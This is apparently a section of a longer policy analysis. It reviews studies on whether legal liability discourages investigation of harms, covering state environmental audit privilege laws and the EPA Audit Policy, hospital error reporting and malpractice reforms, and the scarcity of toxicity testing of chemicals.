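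Oregon passed an audit privilege law in 1993, and other states soon followed. In August 2001, the EPA listed five states with only an audit privilege, one with only immunity and twenty with both. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) explains that a privilege keeps audit reports out of evidence in administrative, civil and sometimes criminal proceedings. A company typically loses the privilege if it fails to correct violations diligently. Immunity protects a company from penalties for violations that it finds in an audit and reports. Privilege therefore makes it safer for a company to investigate and record what it finds, while immunity mainly rewards disclosure.

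The Independence Institute's *Environmental Audits* defended the laws by arguing that they removed a reason for companies not to investigate their own operations. Dana, who later proposed liability relief for companies that test their products, argued against audit privileges in 1996 because he thought they would weaken companies' incentives to prevent and fix violations.

The EPA also opposed the laws and threatened to take back the authority it had given states to run federal pollution programmes. Waste360's *Self-Audits Inspire Leniency From States* reported that some states adopted administrative policies instead of laws because policies were less likely to put that authority at risk. Texas and Michigan amended their laws in 1997 to meet federal requirements on enforcement and public access to information. The Association of Corporate Counsel (ACC), which represents in-house lawyers,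 objected that the federal government was attacking the laws without credible evidence that companies had used them to escape deserved liability.

The EPA offered its own incentive, the Audit Policy, in December 1995. A federal environmental fine has an "economic benefit" part, which takes back what the company gained by breaking the rule, and a "gravity" part, which is the punishment on top. Under the policy, the EPA waives the whole gravity part if a company finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it promptly, corrects it within 60 days and takes steps to prevent another. It waives 75 per cent of that part if the company meets the other conditions but found the violation some other way. The company still pays the economic benefit part, so it cannot profit by breaking a rule and then reporting it.

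The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. It does not make audit reports privileged, although the EPA said it would not routinely ask for them. In 2000, the agency extended the deadline for reporting a violation from 10 to 21 days after discovery. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) counts nearly 3,500 facilities that disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. The policy is still in effect, and the EPA now handles routine disclosures through an online portal.

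### Audit rates with and without protection

In 1995, the accounting firm Price Waterhouse surveyed 369 US companies in 14 sectors about environmental auditing. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws...*, report that 96 per cent said one reason to audit was to find and correct problems before an inspection. This supports the view that the threat of punishment makes companies look for problems, but it is evidence of stated motives, not of how companies would behave under different laws.

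The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which provides research to state lawmakers, made that comparison in a 1998 study. Interviewers questioned environmental managers at 988 manufacturing facilities in 35 states. All the facilities reported toxic releases to the EPA and held at least one major air, water or hazardous waste permit. Any audit law or policy in those states had been in place for at least two years. Stoner and Miller, who worked in the EPA's enforcement office, report the main results. The EPA funded the study but did not design the questions or write the report.

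| | States with an audit law | States with an audit policy | States with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities that audited | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Facilities that audited four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Auditing facilities that had ever disclosed a violation found in an audit | 28% | 29% | 29% |
| Non-auditing facilities that called legal use of the report a very important reason | 47% | 36% | 57% |
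| Non-auditing facilities that called having few compliance problems a very important reason | 39% | 48% | 54% |

Auditing was no more common in states with protective laws. The audit rate rose by four percentage points in those states and by seven in states with neither a law nor a policy, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among facilities that knew their state had an audit law, 62 per cent said the law had no effect on their audit programme and 27 per cent said it had a minor effect.

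The study measured auditing separately from disclosure, which most later studies could not do. The similar rates four years earlier suggest that states with laws had not started out very different, although a few had already passed their laws by then. However, the earlier rates relied on managers' memories, and only 41 per cent of the facilities approached took part. Managers who avoided audits because they feared the results may have been less willing to discuss auditing with an interviewer.

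The study could also have been too small to detect a modest effect. If the facilities were split evenly among the three groups of states, the margin of error for the difference between any two groups would be about six percentage points. The laws could then have raised the audit rate by as much as four points and still produced these results. In states with neither a law nor a policy, 20 per cent of facilities did not audit. Of those, 57 per cent said that fear of the results being used against them legally was a very important reason, which is about 11 per cent of all facilities in those states. The laws therefore probably did not persuade most such facilities to audit, but they could have persuaded a third.

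States with protective laws may also have inspected less. In Stafford's data on hazardous waste facilities, regulators were about a fifth less likely to inspect a typical facility in 2002 if its state had an audit privilege. If the same pattern existed in 1998 and inspections encourage auditing, fewer inspections could have offset an increase in audits due to the privilege, and a simple comparison of audit rates would miss both effects.

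### What companies disclosed to the EPA

The EPA cited the number of disclosures under its policy as evidence of success. Pfaff and Sanchirico obtained files on 137 disclosure cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, and compared these with violations from the EPA's ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 per cent of the disclosed violations but only 17 per cent of the others. The average fine, before any reduction for disclosure, was $5,674 per disclosed violation, compared with $17,800 in ordinary administrative cases and about $527,000 in court cases.

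In one set of disclosures, the telephone company GTE reported 600 violations at 314 facilities, and 511 of the violations were failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

Companies may have been afraid to disclose anything worse, but the structure of the EPA's offer could also explain the pattern. Suppose a violation carries a fine of $100,000 and the EPA has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. A company that stays silent expects to pay $10,000. If $98,000 of the fine is the gravity part, which the EPA waives, disclosure costs only $2,000 and the company saves money by disclosing. But if $50,000 of the fine reflects what the company saved by not installing pollution equipment, disclosure costs $50,000 and staying silent is cheaper. In general, disclosure pays when the gravity share of the fine is greater than the chance of escaping detection. For GTE, the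 gravity part was $2.38 million and the economic benefit only $52,264, so the waiver removed 98 per cent of the fine.

Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggest that reporting failures may be cheaper to find, or that companies confess to minor violations to distract regulators from major ones. The threat of private lawsuits is another possible explanation. Many environmental statutes let citizens sue polluters, and an admission of illegal emissions could help people seek compensation for the harm. The EPA cannot waive these private claims, even if it waives its own penalty. A company that corrects and discloses a missing report generally faces less risk of a private suit. The data could not show how much each explanation contributed.

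These files measure disclosure rather than auditing, and Pfaff and Sanchirico think many audits never reach the EPA. In an earlier theoretical paper, *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000), they proposed basing fines on companies' own investigative efforts. In one version, a regulator would reduce a company's fine to the extent that the company's audit had helped the regulator detect the violation, even if the company had not volunteered the information.

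### Inspections, immunity and self-reporting

Several studies found that companies were more likely to report their own violations when regulators were already watching them. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found more self-reporting among facilities that had recently faced an inspection or enforcement action, or that the EPA had singled out for extra scrutiny. Stretesky and Gabriel (2005) found that companies that disclosed clean-air violations were more likely than companies caught by regulators to be in industries and regions with many inspections.

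*Corporate self-policing and the environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased use of the Audit Policy. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that had known violations but had not used the policy. This comparison group may have hidden an effect. Regulators often discover violations by inspecting, so companies with known violations had probably been inspected more than companies in general.

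Stafford used a much larger comparison group of about 631,000 facilities subject to hazardous waste rules, of which 325 disclosed a violation in 2001. Facilities that regulators had inspected in more of the previous five years were more likely to disclose. This link does not prove that inspections caused the disclosures, because regulators may send inspectors to facilities that have more to disclose. Stafford accounted for past violations but could not observe undetected ones.

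Stafford estimated that state immunity laws increased disclosure, but found no significant effect from privilege laws. For a typical facility, immunity raised the chance of disclosure from about 2 in 10,000 to about 4 in 10,000. The estimated effect was similar among facilities that generated the most waste, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Stafford studied a single year of disclosures, after the laws had passed, so companies in the immunity states may have been more willing to disclose even before the laws passed. Even if immunity caused the difference, the result does not show that companies looked harder for violations, because some may only have become more willing to report those they already knew about.

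Stafford estimated that disclosure reduced a facility's chance of an inspection the following year by about four-fifths on average, which gave companies another reason to disclose. Some may therefore have reported small violations to keep inspectors away, as Pfaff and Sanchirico suspected.

Stoner and Miller describe one EPA programme that did lead to more testing. EPA officials in the Midwest found that most rock-crushing operations in Missouri had never carried out required emissions tests. They offered reduced penalties to companies that came forward within three months. Forty-five companies reported violations at 70 plants, paid an average of about $20,000 each and completed the tests. The EPA then pursued companies that had not come forward, and the last to settle paid about $400,000. Because the programme combined leniency with a threat and had no comparison group, it is unclear which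 of the two persuaded companies to test.

### Effects on pollution and compliance

Guerrero and Innes followed industries in each state from 1989 to 2003 and compared changes in toxic emissions between states that passed different laws. This method removes the effect of permanent differences between states, such as dirtier factories, but other changes that coincided with a law could still bias the results. In the published version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (2013), they report that privilege laws tended to reduce both pollution and inspections. Sweeping immunity laws increased both, which Guerrero and Innes attribute to weaker incentives to prevent pollution. Dana had made a similar objection to audit privileges, but these results do not support it.

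Guerrero and Innes argue that privilege reduced pollution by encouraging companies to audit. Their evidence for a chilling effect is stronger than the NCSL study's, but they inferred the increase in auditing rather than counting audits. Both results could be right if the increase was too small for the NCSL study to detect, or if companies that already audited began to search more thoroughly, which would reduce pollution without changing the share of facilities that audit.

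Michigan has a more direct record of audits because facilities had to file a notice before an audit to qualify for immunity. *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2011) used these notices to study facilities that generated hazardous waste. Larger facilities and those subject to stricter rules were more likely to audit, while facilities with poor compliance records were less likely. After adjusting for possible unobserved differences between facilities that audited and those that did not, the study found no significant long-run effect of auditing on compliance or on the chance of an inspection.

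The notices record a facility's plan to audit even if the facility later disclosed nothing, but they miss audits by companies that did not seek immunity. Michigan had also made audit documents privileged in 1996, so every facility in the study had access to similar protection. The study can therefore test whether audits improved compliance, but not whether protection led to more audits. The low audit rate among facilities with poor records could reflect fear of what an audit would find, or careless management.

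Other research on compliance was more favorable to auditing. *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (2012), a later paper by Evans, Liu and Stafford, describes a study by Madhu Khanna and Diah Widyawati that found better compliance with clean-air rules at facilities whose parent companies had audit programmes. That study covered large listed companies and compliance in the same period, while the Michigan study covered hazardous waste and later compliance. Evans and colleagues also found that estimates of auditing's effect changed when they accounted for whether the parent company or the facility was likely to make decisions.

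*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing later improved their compliance and environmental performance. An earlier version found strong evidence of improvement only among facilities with clean past records. Both versions examine what happened after companies disclosed violations, so they provide less evidence about companies that audited without telling the EPA.

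### Why companies feared audits but still did them

Only about a fifth of the facilities in the NCSL study did not audit, though fear of legal consequences was common among them. Most facilities audited whether or not their state protected them. Ninety per cent said that measuring compliance and finding violations before an inspector did were very important reasons for auditing. A manager who expects an inspection can worry about keeping a damaging report on file and still decide that it is riskier not to know about violations.

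This fits the economic models, in which a company benefits from investigating when outsiders are likely to find the problem anyway. The facilities in the NCSL study all held major permits, which made them likely to be inspected. In Stafford's data, regulators inspected 15 per cent of large waste generators in 2001 but 3 per cent of all facilities. About 90 per cent of all facilities had not been inspected in the previous five years. The models predict that liability deters investigation most at these rarely inspected facilities, many of which were too small for the NCSL study.

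The state laws also left much of the legal risk in place. A state privilege generally does not apply in federal court when the claim arises under federal law, and the EPA could still bring its own cases. Among non-auditing facilities in states with protective laws, 47 per cent still rated the fear that audit results would be used against them legally as very important. Companies may have found the laws too weak to rely on. The lack of a difference between states is therefore better evidence about these laws than about what companies would do if they faced no liability.

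Some of the fear may have been exaggerated. Stoner and Miller say that the EPA had used audits in few enforcement actions and conclude that the concern was based more on perception than reality. But companies act on perceived risk, and a count of enforcement actions leaves out private lawsuits and the times a company's lawyer advised against an audit.

Fear of liability could also have changed how companies audited. A facility counts as auditing whether it hires outside experts and writes a full report or checks its easiest permits and discusses the results without writing them down. The NCSL found that more than three-quarters of facilities had conducted at least three audits in four years, but this does not show how thorough the audits were or what the auditors wrote down.

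### How far the results apply to product research

An environmental auditor usually checks whether a facility has met a list of legal duties, such as emissions limits or reporting deadlines. The cosmetics company in the earlier example has no such list for an unknown disease that might appear years later. To study that risk, it must decide which harm to look for, how long to follow its customers and whether a small increase in illness is real. A company that cancels such a study may break no specific rule, and an inspector is unlikely to run it instead.

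Finding a problem also has different consequences. Many audit violations have a known penalty and a quick remedy, such as sending in a missing form, and the EPA can fine a company for a missing report without proving that anyone was injured. Evidence that the cream is harmful could bring damages claims from past customers. Product research is so risky for a manufacturer because it can supply the missing proof that a product caused an injury, which an audit of paperwork rarely does. A company could therefore audit freely under these rules and still avoid long-term studies of its products.

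A company investigating illegal emissions that may have made people nearby ill is in a position closer to the cosmetics company's, because it may find evidence that helps many people sue. But companies rarely disclosed illegal emissions to the EPA, and the agency's policy excludes violations that caused serious harm. The disclosure records therefore contain little evidence about whether companies investigated when they had the most to lose in damages.

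## Hospitals and medical error, 1985–2022

A hospital that investigates why a patient died may produce the evidence the family needs to sue. In this respect it is more like a cosmetics company studying the risks of its product than a factory checking that it complies with its permits. For years, American doctors had responded to malpractice suits by saying that medical errors were rare. By 1999, many accepted that errors were common and argued instead that lawsuits kept people from reporting and studying them.

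In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, published *To Err Is Human*, which estimated that preventable errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. The institute wanted hospitals to collect reports of errors, including harmless ones, and fix the systems that led to them. It warned that staff would not report errors if plaintiffs could obtain the reports, and recommended making the reports confidential.

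In the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, Congress protected some patient safety data from use in lawsuits. Schwartz (2013) explains in *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* that patient safety organisations set up under the Act gather data and look for patterns, and that plaintiffs cannot obtain the data these organisations collect. Every state already partly protected peer review, in which clinicians assess a colleague's work. American hospitals therefore face lawsuits but can keep many of their internal inquiries out of court, which manufacturers generally cannot do. In 2010, the Government Accountability Office concluded that too few of the new organisations had begun receiving data for anyone to judge the Act's effect.

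### A belief with little research behind it

Hyman and Silver (2005), in *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.*, looked for research showing that malpractice suits discourage error reporting and found none. The two law professors had once repeated the claim themselves. The Institute of Medicine's report cited hundreds of studies, but none on this point. Lucian Leape, a doctor and leading advocate of error reporting, wrote in 2002 that nobody had demonstrated a link between reporting and litigation.

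Hyman and Silver then examined situations in which doctors had less reason to fear a lawsuit, such as errors that do no harm and so give the patient nothing to sue over. In a survey by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, only 30 per cent of respondents thought staff very likely to report an error that reached a patient but did no harm, and only 8 per cent thought them very likely to report a hazard that had not yet caused an error. Michael Leonard, an anaesthesiologist in Denver, gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of the drug that reverses it, but the patient was not injured. Four of his five partners had made the same mistake, and none had volunteered it. A pharmacist relabelled the drug and moved it to a separate drawer only after Leonard raised the problem.

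Another example is the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. Patients can sue the agency but not its doctors and nurses, yet a 1987 government review found that its facilities significantly under-reported safety incidents. The staff's protection from lawsuits did not change between 1988 and 1992, but the agency's managers later said that reports of adverse drug reactions rose from 22 a year to about 4,000 over that period, after the agency put more emphasis on reporting them.

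New Zealand goes further and compensates injured patients without requiring proof of fault. Schwartz cites research finding that doctors there under-report errors almost as much as American doctors do. In the United States, doctors in specialties with few lawsuits do not report more errors than other doctors. A 2003 survey of the 50 states found similar under-reporting whether or not the reporting system was confidential, which casts some doubt on the reasoning behind the 2005 Act.

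These comparisons show that removing the threat of a lawsuit is not enough to make doctors report errors, but they do not rule out a smaller effect of liability, which shame and lack of time could hide by keeping reporting low everywhere. Doctors under a no-fault scheme also still face complaints and professional discipline. Hyman and Silver accept that liability may discourage doctors from telling patients about errors, but argue that this matters less for safety, since a hospital can study and correct a mistake without telling the patient.

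### What anaesthesiologists learned from lawsuits

Anaesthesia is the best-known example of lawsuits leading to safety research. In the early 1980s, American anaesthesiologists in many areas paid two to three times the average doctor's premium for malpractice insurance. Anaesthesia injuries accounted for 3 per cent of paid malpractice claims but 11 per cent of the money paid out, because a patient deprived of oxygen can die or suffer permanent brain damage.

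Ellison Pierce, who led the profession's safety campaign, said he and other doctors had long known many of these injuries were preventable, but that the profession had done little about them. He credited two pressures with changing this. One was the cost of malpractice claims, which had made anaesthesiologists fear they would not be able to get insurance. The other was a programme that ABC broadcast in April 1982. Its title included a prediction that 6,000 people would die or suffer brain damage. For months afterwards, patients arriving for surgery asked whether the anaesthetic was safe.

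The American Society of Anesthesiologists began its campaign in 1983. From the mid-1980s, its researchers collected closed claims, which are insurers' files on malpractice cases that have ended. A file could contain the anaesthesia record, statements from the staff, expert reviews, summaries of sworn testimony and the amount paid. The researchers coded each case and looked for patterns. If anaesthesia kills one patient in 10,000, a hospital that gives 10,000 anaesthetics a year will see about one death a year, too few to reveal a pattern. The insurers' files covered accidents at many hospitals, and lawyers and experts had already investigated those accidents.

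The claims showed that human error caused a very large share of the injuries. According to one analysis, at least 80 per cent of claims involving lack of oxygen resulted from human error. The society responded with mandatory standards for monitoring patients. Anaesthesiologists also standardised how their machines worked, fitted them with safety devices and shortened trainees' hours. Two instruments were especially useful. A pulse oximeter measures oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath. Together they can reveal a problem before it causes brain damage. In Massachusetts, expensive claims for oxygen deprivation disappeared in 1988, when virtually all anaesthesiologists began using both.

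Across the country, deaths and permanent brain injuries fell from 56 per cent of anaesthesia claims in the 1970s to 31 per cent in the 1990s. The insurer for Harvard's hospitals cut an anaesthesiologist's premium from $17,690 to $11,750 in one year.

How far the death rate fell is less clear. Schwartz, like Hyman and Silver, repeats the usual account that it dropped from between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200,000 in about a decade. But Robert Lagasse reported in 2002 that the rate had been stable at about 1 in 13,000. Defenders of the usual account reply that anaesthesiologists now treat much frailer patients. The rate also depends on which deaths are counted. An older British estimate put deaths caused solely by anaesthesia at 1 in 10,000 patients, and deaths to which it may have contributed at 1 in 1,700. Comparing a broad count from one decade with a narrow count from the next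 would exaggerate the improvement.

Liability probably did much to make anaesthesiologists study their mistakes, since the leader of the campaign said so and the premiums gave them an obvious motive. Its contribution to the lives saved is harder to establish because the television programme and the new monitors arrived in the same period, and there was no comparison group. Obstetricians also faced very high premiums, yet Hyman and Silver describe anaesthesia as the only field of medicine that approaches industrial standards of quality.

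The circumstances also favoured research. When a healthy patient fails to wake up after a routine operation, the family will suspect the anaesthetic, so the injury is likely to be attributed to it even without a study. The cases in the files were already over, so studying them could not increase the damages. Anaesthesiologists still worried about creating new evidence. Many assumed that written safety guidelines would help plaintiffs' lawyers, but Pierce said this had not happened.

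### Doctors in the United States and Canada

Doctors' stated fears may be a poor guide to their behaviour, as managers' fears were with pollution audits. One way to test this is to compare doctors who face different risks of being sued. Hyman and Silver cite a 1987 estimate that an American doctor was at least five times as likely to be sued as a Canadian one.

*US and Canadian physicians' attitudes and experiences regarding disclosing errors to patients* (Gallagher and colleagues, 2006) reports a survey of 2,637 doctors in Canada and in Washington and Missouri, two states that the American Medical Association considered in a liability crisis. Attitudes and experiences were similar in the two countries. According to Infection Control Today, 98 per cent of the doctors supported telling patients about serious errors, but only 58 per cent had ever done so. Doctors who thought a lawsuit more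 likely were no less supportive of disclosure. Gallagher told American Medical News (2006) that the culture of medicine might explain doctors' attitudes much better than the threat of lawsuits.

But when 98 per cent of people agree with a statement, agreement can't differ much between countries. *Choosing your words carefully*, a companion paper from the same survey, reports what doctors said they would tell the patient in a particular case. Canadians said they would disclose more. Other differences between the two countries could explain this, but it is what the chilling-effect claim would predict.

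Doctors were also less open about errors that a patient was less likely to notice. Fifty-one per cent would explicitly mention a more apparent error, compared with 32 per cent for a less apparent one. The economic models predict more silence when outsiders are unlikely to discover the harm, though embarrassment could produce the same pattern. HospiMedica's *Some Doctors Hesitant to Disclose Medical Errors* reports that doctors' beliefs about how disclosure affects malpractice risk helped predict how much they would tell the patient. Fear of liability may therefore change what doctors tell patients without changing what they think they should tell them. Neither paper tested whether this fear changes how thoroughly doctors investigate errors.

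### The doctor's fear and the hospital's interest

A doctor and a hospital can have opposite interests after an error. A doctor who reports the error risks a lawsuit, professional discipline and an entry in the federal database of malpractice payments. The hospital benefits from learning what went wrong, because it may have to pay for the next injury of the same kind.

From the 1970s, hospitals hired risk managers to reduce the cost of malpractice claims, and for decades these managers told staff not to talk about errors because plaintiffs would use what they said. To find out whether this was still true, Schwartz interviewed 35 people, most of whom managed risk or patient safety at hospitals, and surveyed the roughly 5,250 members of a national association of risk managers. She received 413 usable responses, a rate of about 8 per cent.

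Most respondents said that their hospitals used lawsuits to improve safety. Eighty-six per cent said their hospitals often or sometimes reviewed new claims for lessons, and 81 per cent said the same of evidence from discovery. Hospitals also learned from lawsuits about errors they had missed. Fifty-eight per cent of respondents said that more than one claim in ten involved an allegation they had not known about.

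One interviewee explained that mistakes can go unreported because nobody notices them at the time. For example, a hospital reads a patient's X-ray as normal, and three years later the patient turns out to have lung cancer. A study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston found that errors in diagnosis and treatment made up almost 25 per cent of the malpractice claims it examined but only 1.1 per cent of the incidents in the hospital's reporting system.

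The interviews also contain direct evidence that liability discourages investigation. South Carolina protects peer reviews by doctors but not those by nurses. A risk manager at a small hospital there said it did not hold nurse peer reviews for this reason, even though they could be very useful for safety. Another hospital asked staff to write additional comments about an incident on a separate sheet that plaintiffs could not obtain. This practice affects how people record an investigation but does not prevent it.

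Privilege seems to have worked as its supporters promised at two other hospitals, which had limited their discussions of open lawsuits because they feared creating evidence. One had recently gained protection under the 2005 Act, and its risk manager said staff could now discuss problems immediately instead of waiting for a case to close. The other expected the same change.

Privilege had less effect on whether hospitals had a policy of apologising for substandard care. Eighty-four per cent of hospitals had such a policy in states that kept apologies out of evidence, compared with 80 per cent in other states, and the difference was not statistically significant. Risk managers told Schwartz that they would apologise with or without this protection, often because the facts would come out in discovery. She did not test whether doctors followed the policies.

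Other research suggests that doctors often did not tell the hospital about errors they knew of. Lori Andrews, whose work Schwartz describes, studied a hospital where doctors discussed serious errors at their rounds and meetings. More than half of the patients involved never appeared in the hospital's incident reports or its files on potential claims. Senior doctors told new trainees not to fill in incident reports. The doctors had looked into these errors, at least informally, but did not record many of them where the hospital could learn from them. Fear of lawsuits could explain this, but so could fear of the hospital.

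Schwartz's survey probably overstates how open hospitals are. Risk managers who saw no value in lawsuits had less reason to answer, and hospitals with more than 400 beds made up 41 per cent of the sample but about 9 per cent of US hospitals. Outside pressure had also grown after 2001, when the main hospital accreditation body began requiring hospitals to tell patients about bad outcomes. The survey is good evidence that many hospitals learn from lawsuits, but it cannot show whether they would investigate more or less if patients could not sue.

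### Telling patients and offering to pay

Some hospitals went further and began to admit errors and offer compensation before patients sued. In 2007, David Studdert and colleagues at Harvard predicted that widespread disclosure would lead to more claims and higher costs. Many injured patients do not know that an error harmed them and would learn this through disclosure.

Disclosing errors could dissuade most of the patients who would otherwise claim and still raise a hospital's costs, because it could also prompt claims from others. Suppose negligence injures 1,000 patients and 30 of them would claim without disclosure. If disclosure dissuades half of those 30 but prompts 3 per cent of the other 970 to claim, the number of claims rises from 30 to about 44.

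The veterans' hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, had begun such a programme in 1987, after losing several expensive cases. Its staff investigated possible malpractice and told patients about errors they would probably never have discovered, tracking down those who had gone home. Compared with 35 other veterans' hospitals, Lexington was in the top quarter for the number of claims but the bottom quarter for payments. Studdert and colleagues were therefore right about the number of claims at Lexington, but the hospital settled those claims cheaply.

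The University of Michigan's hospitals adopted a similar policy after 2001. Until then, one of Schwartz's interviewees said, the legal team's advice after an accident had been to "shut up". Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that after the change, the average monthly rate of new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and the average cost of a lawsuit fell from $405,921 to $228,308.

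The fall in claims at Michigan was the opposite of what Studdert and colleagues had predicted, but the Michigan study had no comparison group, and claims were also falling elsewhere in the state during its later years. Kachalia and colleagues later compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted similar programmes with hospitals that had not. Their 2018 results showed better trends in new claims and legal defence costs at some of the four hospitals and worse trends at none. Disclosure therefore did not produce the surge in litigation that hospitals had feared, although the savings at Michigan may not be typical.

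Lexington and Michigan had also reduced the conflict between doctor and hospital. Patients could not sue Lexington's doctors personally. Michigan employed its doctors, insured them itself and often accepted legal responsibility in their place. A hospital whose doctors are independent and buy their own insurance cannot so easily promise them that admitting an error will have no consequences for them.

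Programmes in which hospitals apologise to or compensate patients injured by errors give hospitals more reason to investigate, because a hospital must find out what happened before it can decide whether to apologise or pay. But a hospital error usually injures one identifiable patient. A policy that saves money with individual patients could ruin a cosmetics company, which might owe damages to everyone who had used its cream.

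### What happened when states capped damages

If fear of lawsuits kept hospitals from learning from their errors, and this mattered more than any extra care that lawsuits encouraged, weaker liability should make patients safer. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, an early test in New York hospitals, instead found that negligent injuries were less common where the risk of a malpractice claim was higher. The result was not statistically significant, so it could have been a coincidence.

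Changes in state law allowed a better test. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped the damages that malpractice victims could receive for pain and other non-economic harm. Such caps reduce doctors' and hospitals' exposure to liability. Myungho Paik, Bernard Black and David Hyman found strong evidence that they lower both the number of claims and the average payment, in a study summarised by the consumer group Public Citizen.

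Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, compared changes in patient safety in the five states with changes in states that had not adopted caps. They measured preventable harm in hospitals using a federal health agency's standard indicators. Preventable injuries generally became more common after the caps, relative to the comparison states. Deaths did not increase, according to Relias Media, a publisher for health professionals.

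Frakes and Jena (2014) found a smaller effect in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, which also studied damage caps and similar reforms, using national hospital data from 1979 to 2005. They estimated that the existing liability system improves care modestly at most.

Neither study found the improvement in safety that supporters of the chilling-effect claim would expect from weaker liability. But both measured the quality of care, not how much hospitals investigated their errors. Hospitals in the five states could have investigated as much as before while their doctors became less careful. They could even have investigated more, if the harm from less careful doctors outweighed the benefit of what the hospitals learned.

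Better record-keeping could also explain part of the increase that Zabinski and Black found. Their indicators come from hospitals' records of patients' stays, and staff who worry less about lawsuits may record complications more fully. A hospital can leave a minor complication out of a patient's record much more easily than a death, so the lack of any increase in deaths is consistent with this explanation, but also with a real increase in nonfatal injuries.

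## Makers of chemicals, drugs and medical devices, 1991–2024

The "immunity for ignorance" that Wagner described is strongest for toxic products. Unlike a hospital, which can usually identify the patient it injured, a chemical manufacturer may never learn that its product made someone ill 20 years later unless somebody studies the question. In her 1997 article, Wagner used a survey of toxicity testing, a comparison of 43 chemicals and the histories of companies that had ended up in court as evidence that manufacturers took advantage of this immunity.

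### How little testing outsiders could find

Science cannot settle every question about a chemical. Researchers would need three million exposed mice and three million unexposed ones to show with 95 per cent confidence that a substance causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. Wagner distinguishes such questions from those that remain open only because nobody has paid for the research. She objects that courts hold both kinds of ignorance against the plaintiff.

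Much of the missing research was routine testing. In 1984 the National Research Council listed 33 laboratory tests that together give a rough idea of whether a chemical causes cancer, birth defects or nerve damage. One or two tests are enough for a first screening, and the cheapest useful one cost less than $10,000. Yet the council found no toxicity information for most unregulated chemicals.

| Type of substance | Number of substances | Enough data for at least a partial health assessment | No toxicity information |
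|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 1,815 | 36% | 25% |
| Pesticides and their inactive ingredients | 3,350 | 34% | 38% |
| Food additives | 8,627 | 19% | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 3,410 | 16% | 56% |
| Unregulated chemicals in commerce | 48,523 | about 10% | about 80% |

Wagner reports much higher shares, 94 per cent for pesticides and 92 per cent for drugs, but these appear to count only substances that already had a minimum of data. Among all pesticides and drugs, about a third had enough data. Regulated products were therefore about three times as likely as unregulated chemicals to have enough data, rather than nine times as likely based on Wagner's shares.

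The council also found that companies making at least a million pounds of a chemical a year had tested it no more often than companies making less. A company that sells more of a chemical exposes more people and would owe more if someone traced an illness to it. If fear of paying for injuries led companies to test, they should have tested the widely sold chemicals more often. Either they expected nobody to trace illnesses to these chemicals, or liability had little influence on whether they tested.

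### Weak regulation and weak demand

Weak demand for safety testing and weak regulation could also explain the lack of data. Buyers mostly assume that products are safe and cannot tell a tested chemical from an untested one, so a company earns little by testing. Regulators could have made up for this weak incentive, but seldom did.

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA could order a company to test a chemical only after finding that it might present an unreasonable risk or that many people might be exposed to it. The agency therefore needed some evidence about a chemical before it could demand more. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) concluded that the law's standards were so high that they had usually discouraged the agency from restricting chemicals. About 62,000 of the 72,000 chemicals on the agency's list were already on sale when it began reviewing new ones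 in 1979. The agency had received complete test data for six chemicals by 1989, according to an earlier GAO report that Wagner cites.

In 1991, GAO reported that the agency had evaluated companies' test data on 13 chemicals and found three of them harmful. Two caused birth defects, and workers were exposed to both above safe levels. One of the two, used mainly to make nylon, affected an estimated 839,000 workers.

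Companies could also fear regulators more than plaintiffs. Wagner (2004) argued in *Commons Ignorance* that environmental laws do not require companies to study the harm they may cause, and subject companies that do study it to more regulation. This would still have a chilling effect on research, but one that shielding companies from lawsuits would not remove. The threat from regulators may have been modest, however, since only about 10 per cent of the new chemicals that companies reported to the EPA were eventually restricted in some way.

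Wagner acknowledged in 1997 that there was no way to prove that liability rules made manufacturers avoid learning about latent harms. Her figures more firmly support a weaker conclusion, that the threat of lawsuits had not been enough to make most chemical companies test their products. This counts against the rival claim that liability leads companies to test, at least for illnesses that are hard to trace. It does not establish that companies would have tested more if nobody could sue them.

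### Lawsuits followed research on people

Wagner compared 43 chemicals to try to measure the effect of liability more directly. She chose them from chemicals whose releases factories must report to the government, concentrating on those with little safety information. For each, she counted patents, animal studies, studies of human populations and published court opinions about injuries.

The number of court opinions rose closely with the number of population studies (the correlation was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). Wagner took this as evidence that research leads to lawsuits. Claims against the manufacturer of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, fit this interpretation, as they increased after a 1979 study suggested a link with birth defects.

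But lawsuits can also lead to research. Joseph Sanders, whose history of the Bendectin litigation Wagner used, found that the mass of claims drew publicity, which in turn drew scientists and funding. Because the correlation is based on only 43 chemicals, a few heavily litigated ones could account for much of it.

Most of the studies did not come from manufacturers. Wagner could identify the authors of 195 studies on people, and 95 per cent of these studies came from universities or research institutes, although manufacturers may have paid for some of them. A company that avoided research could not have prevented those studies, only avoided adding its own evidence to them.

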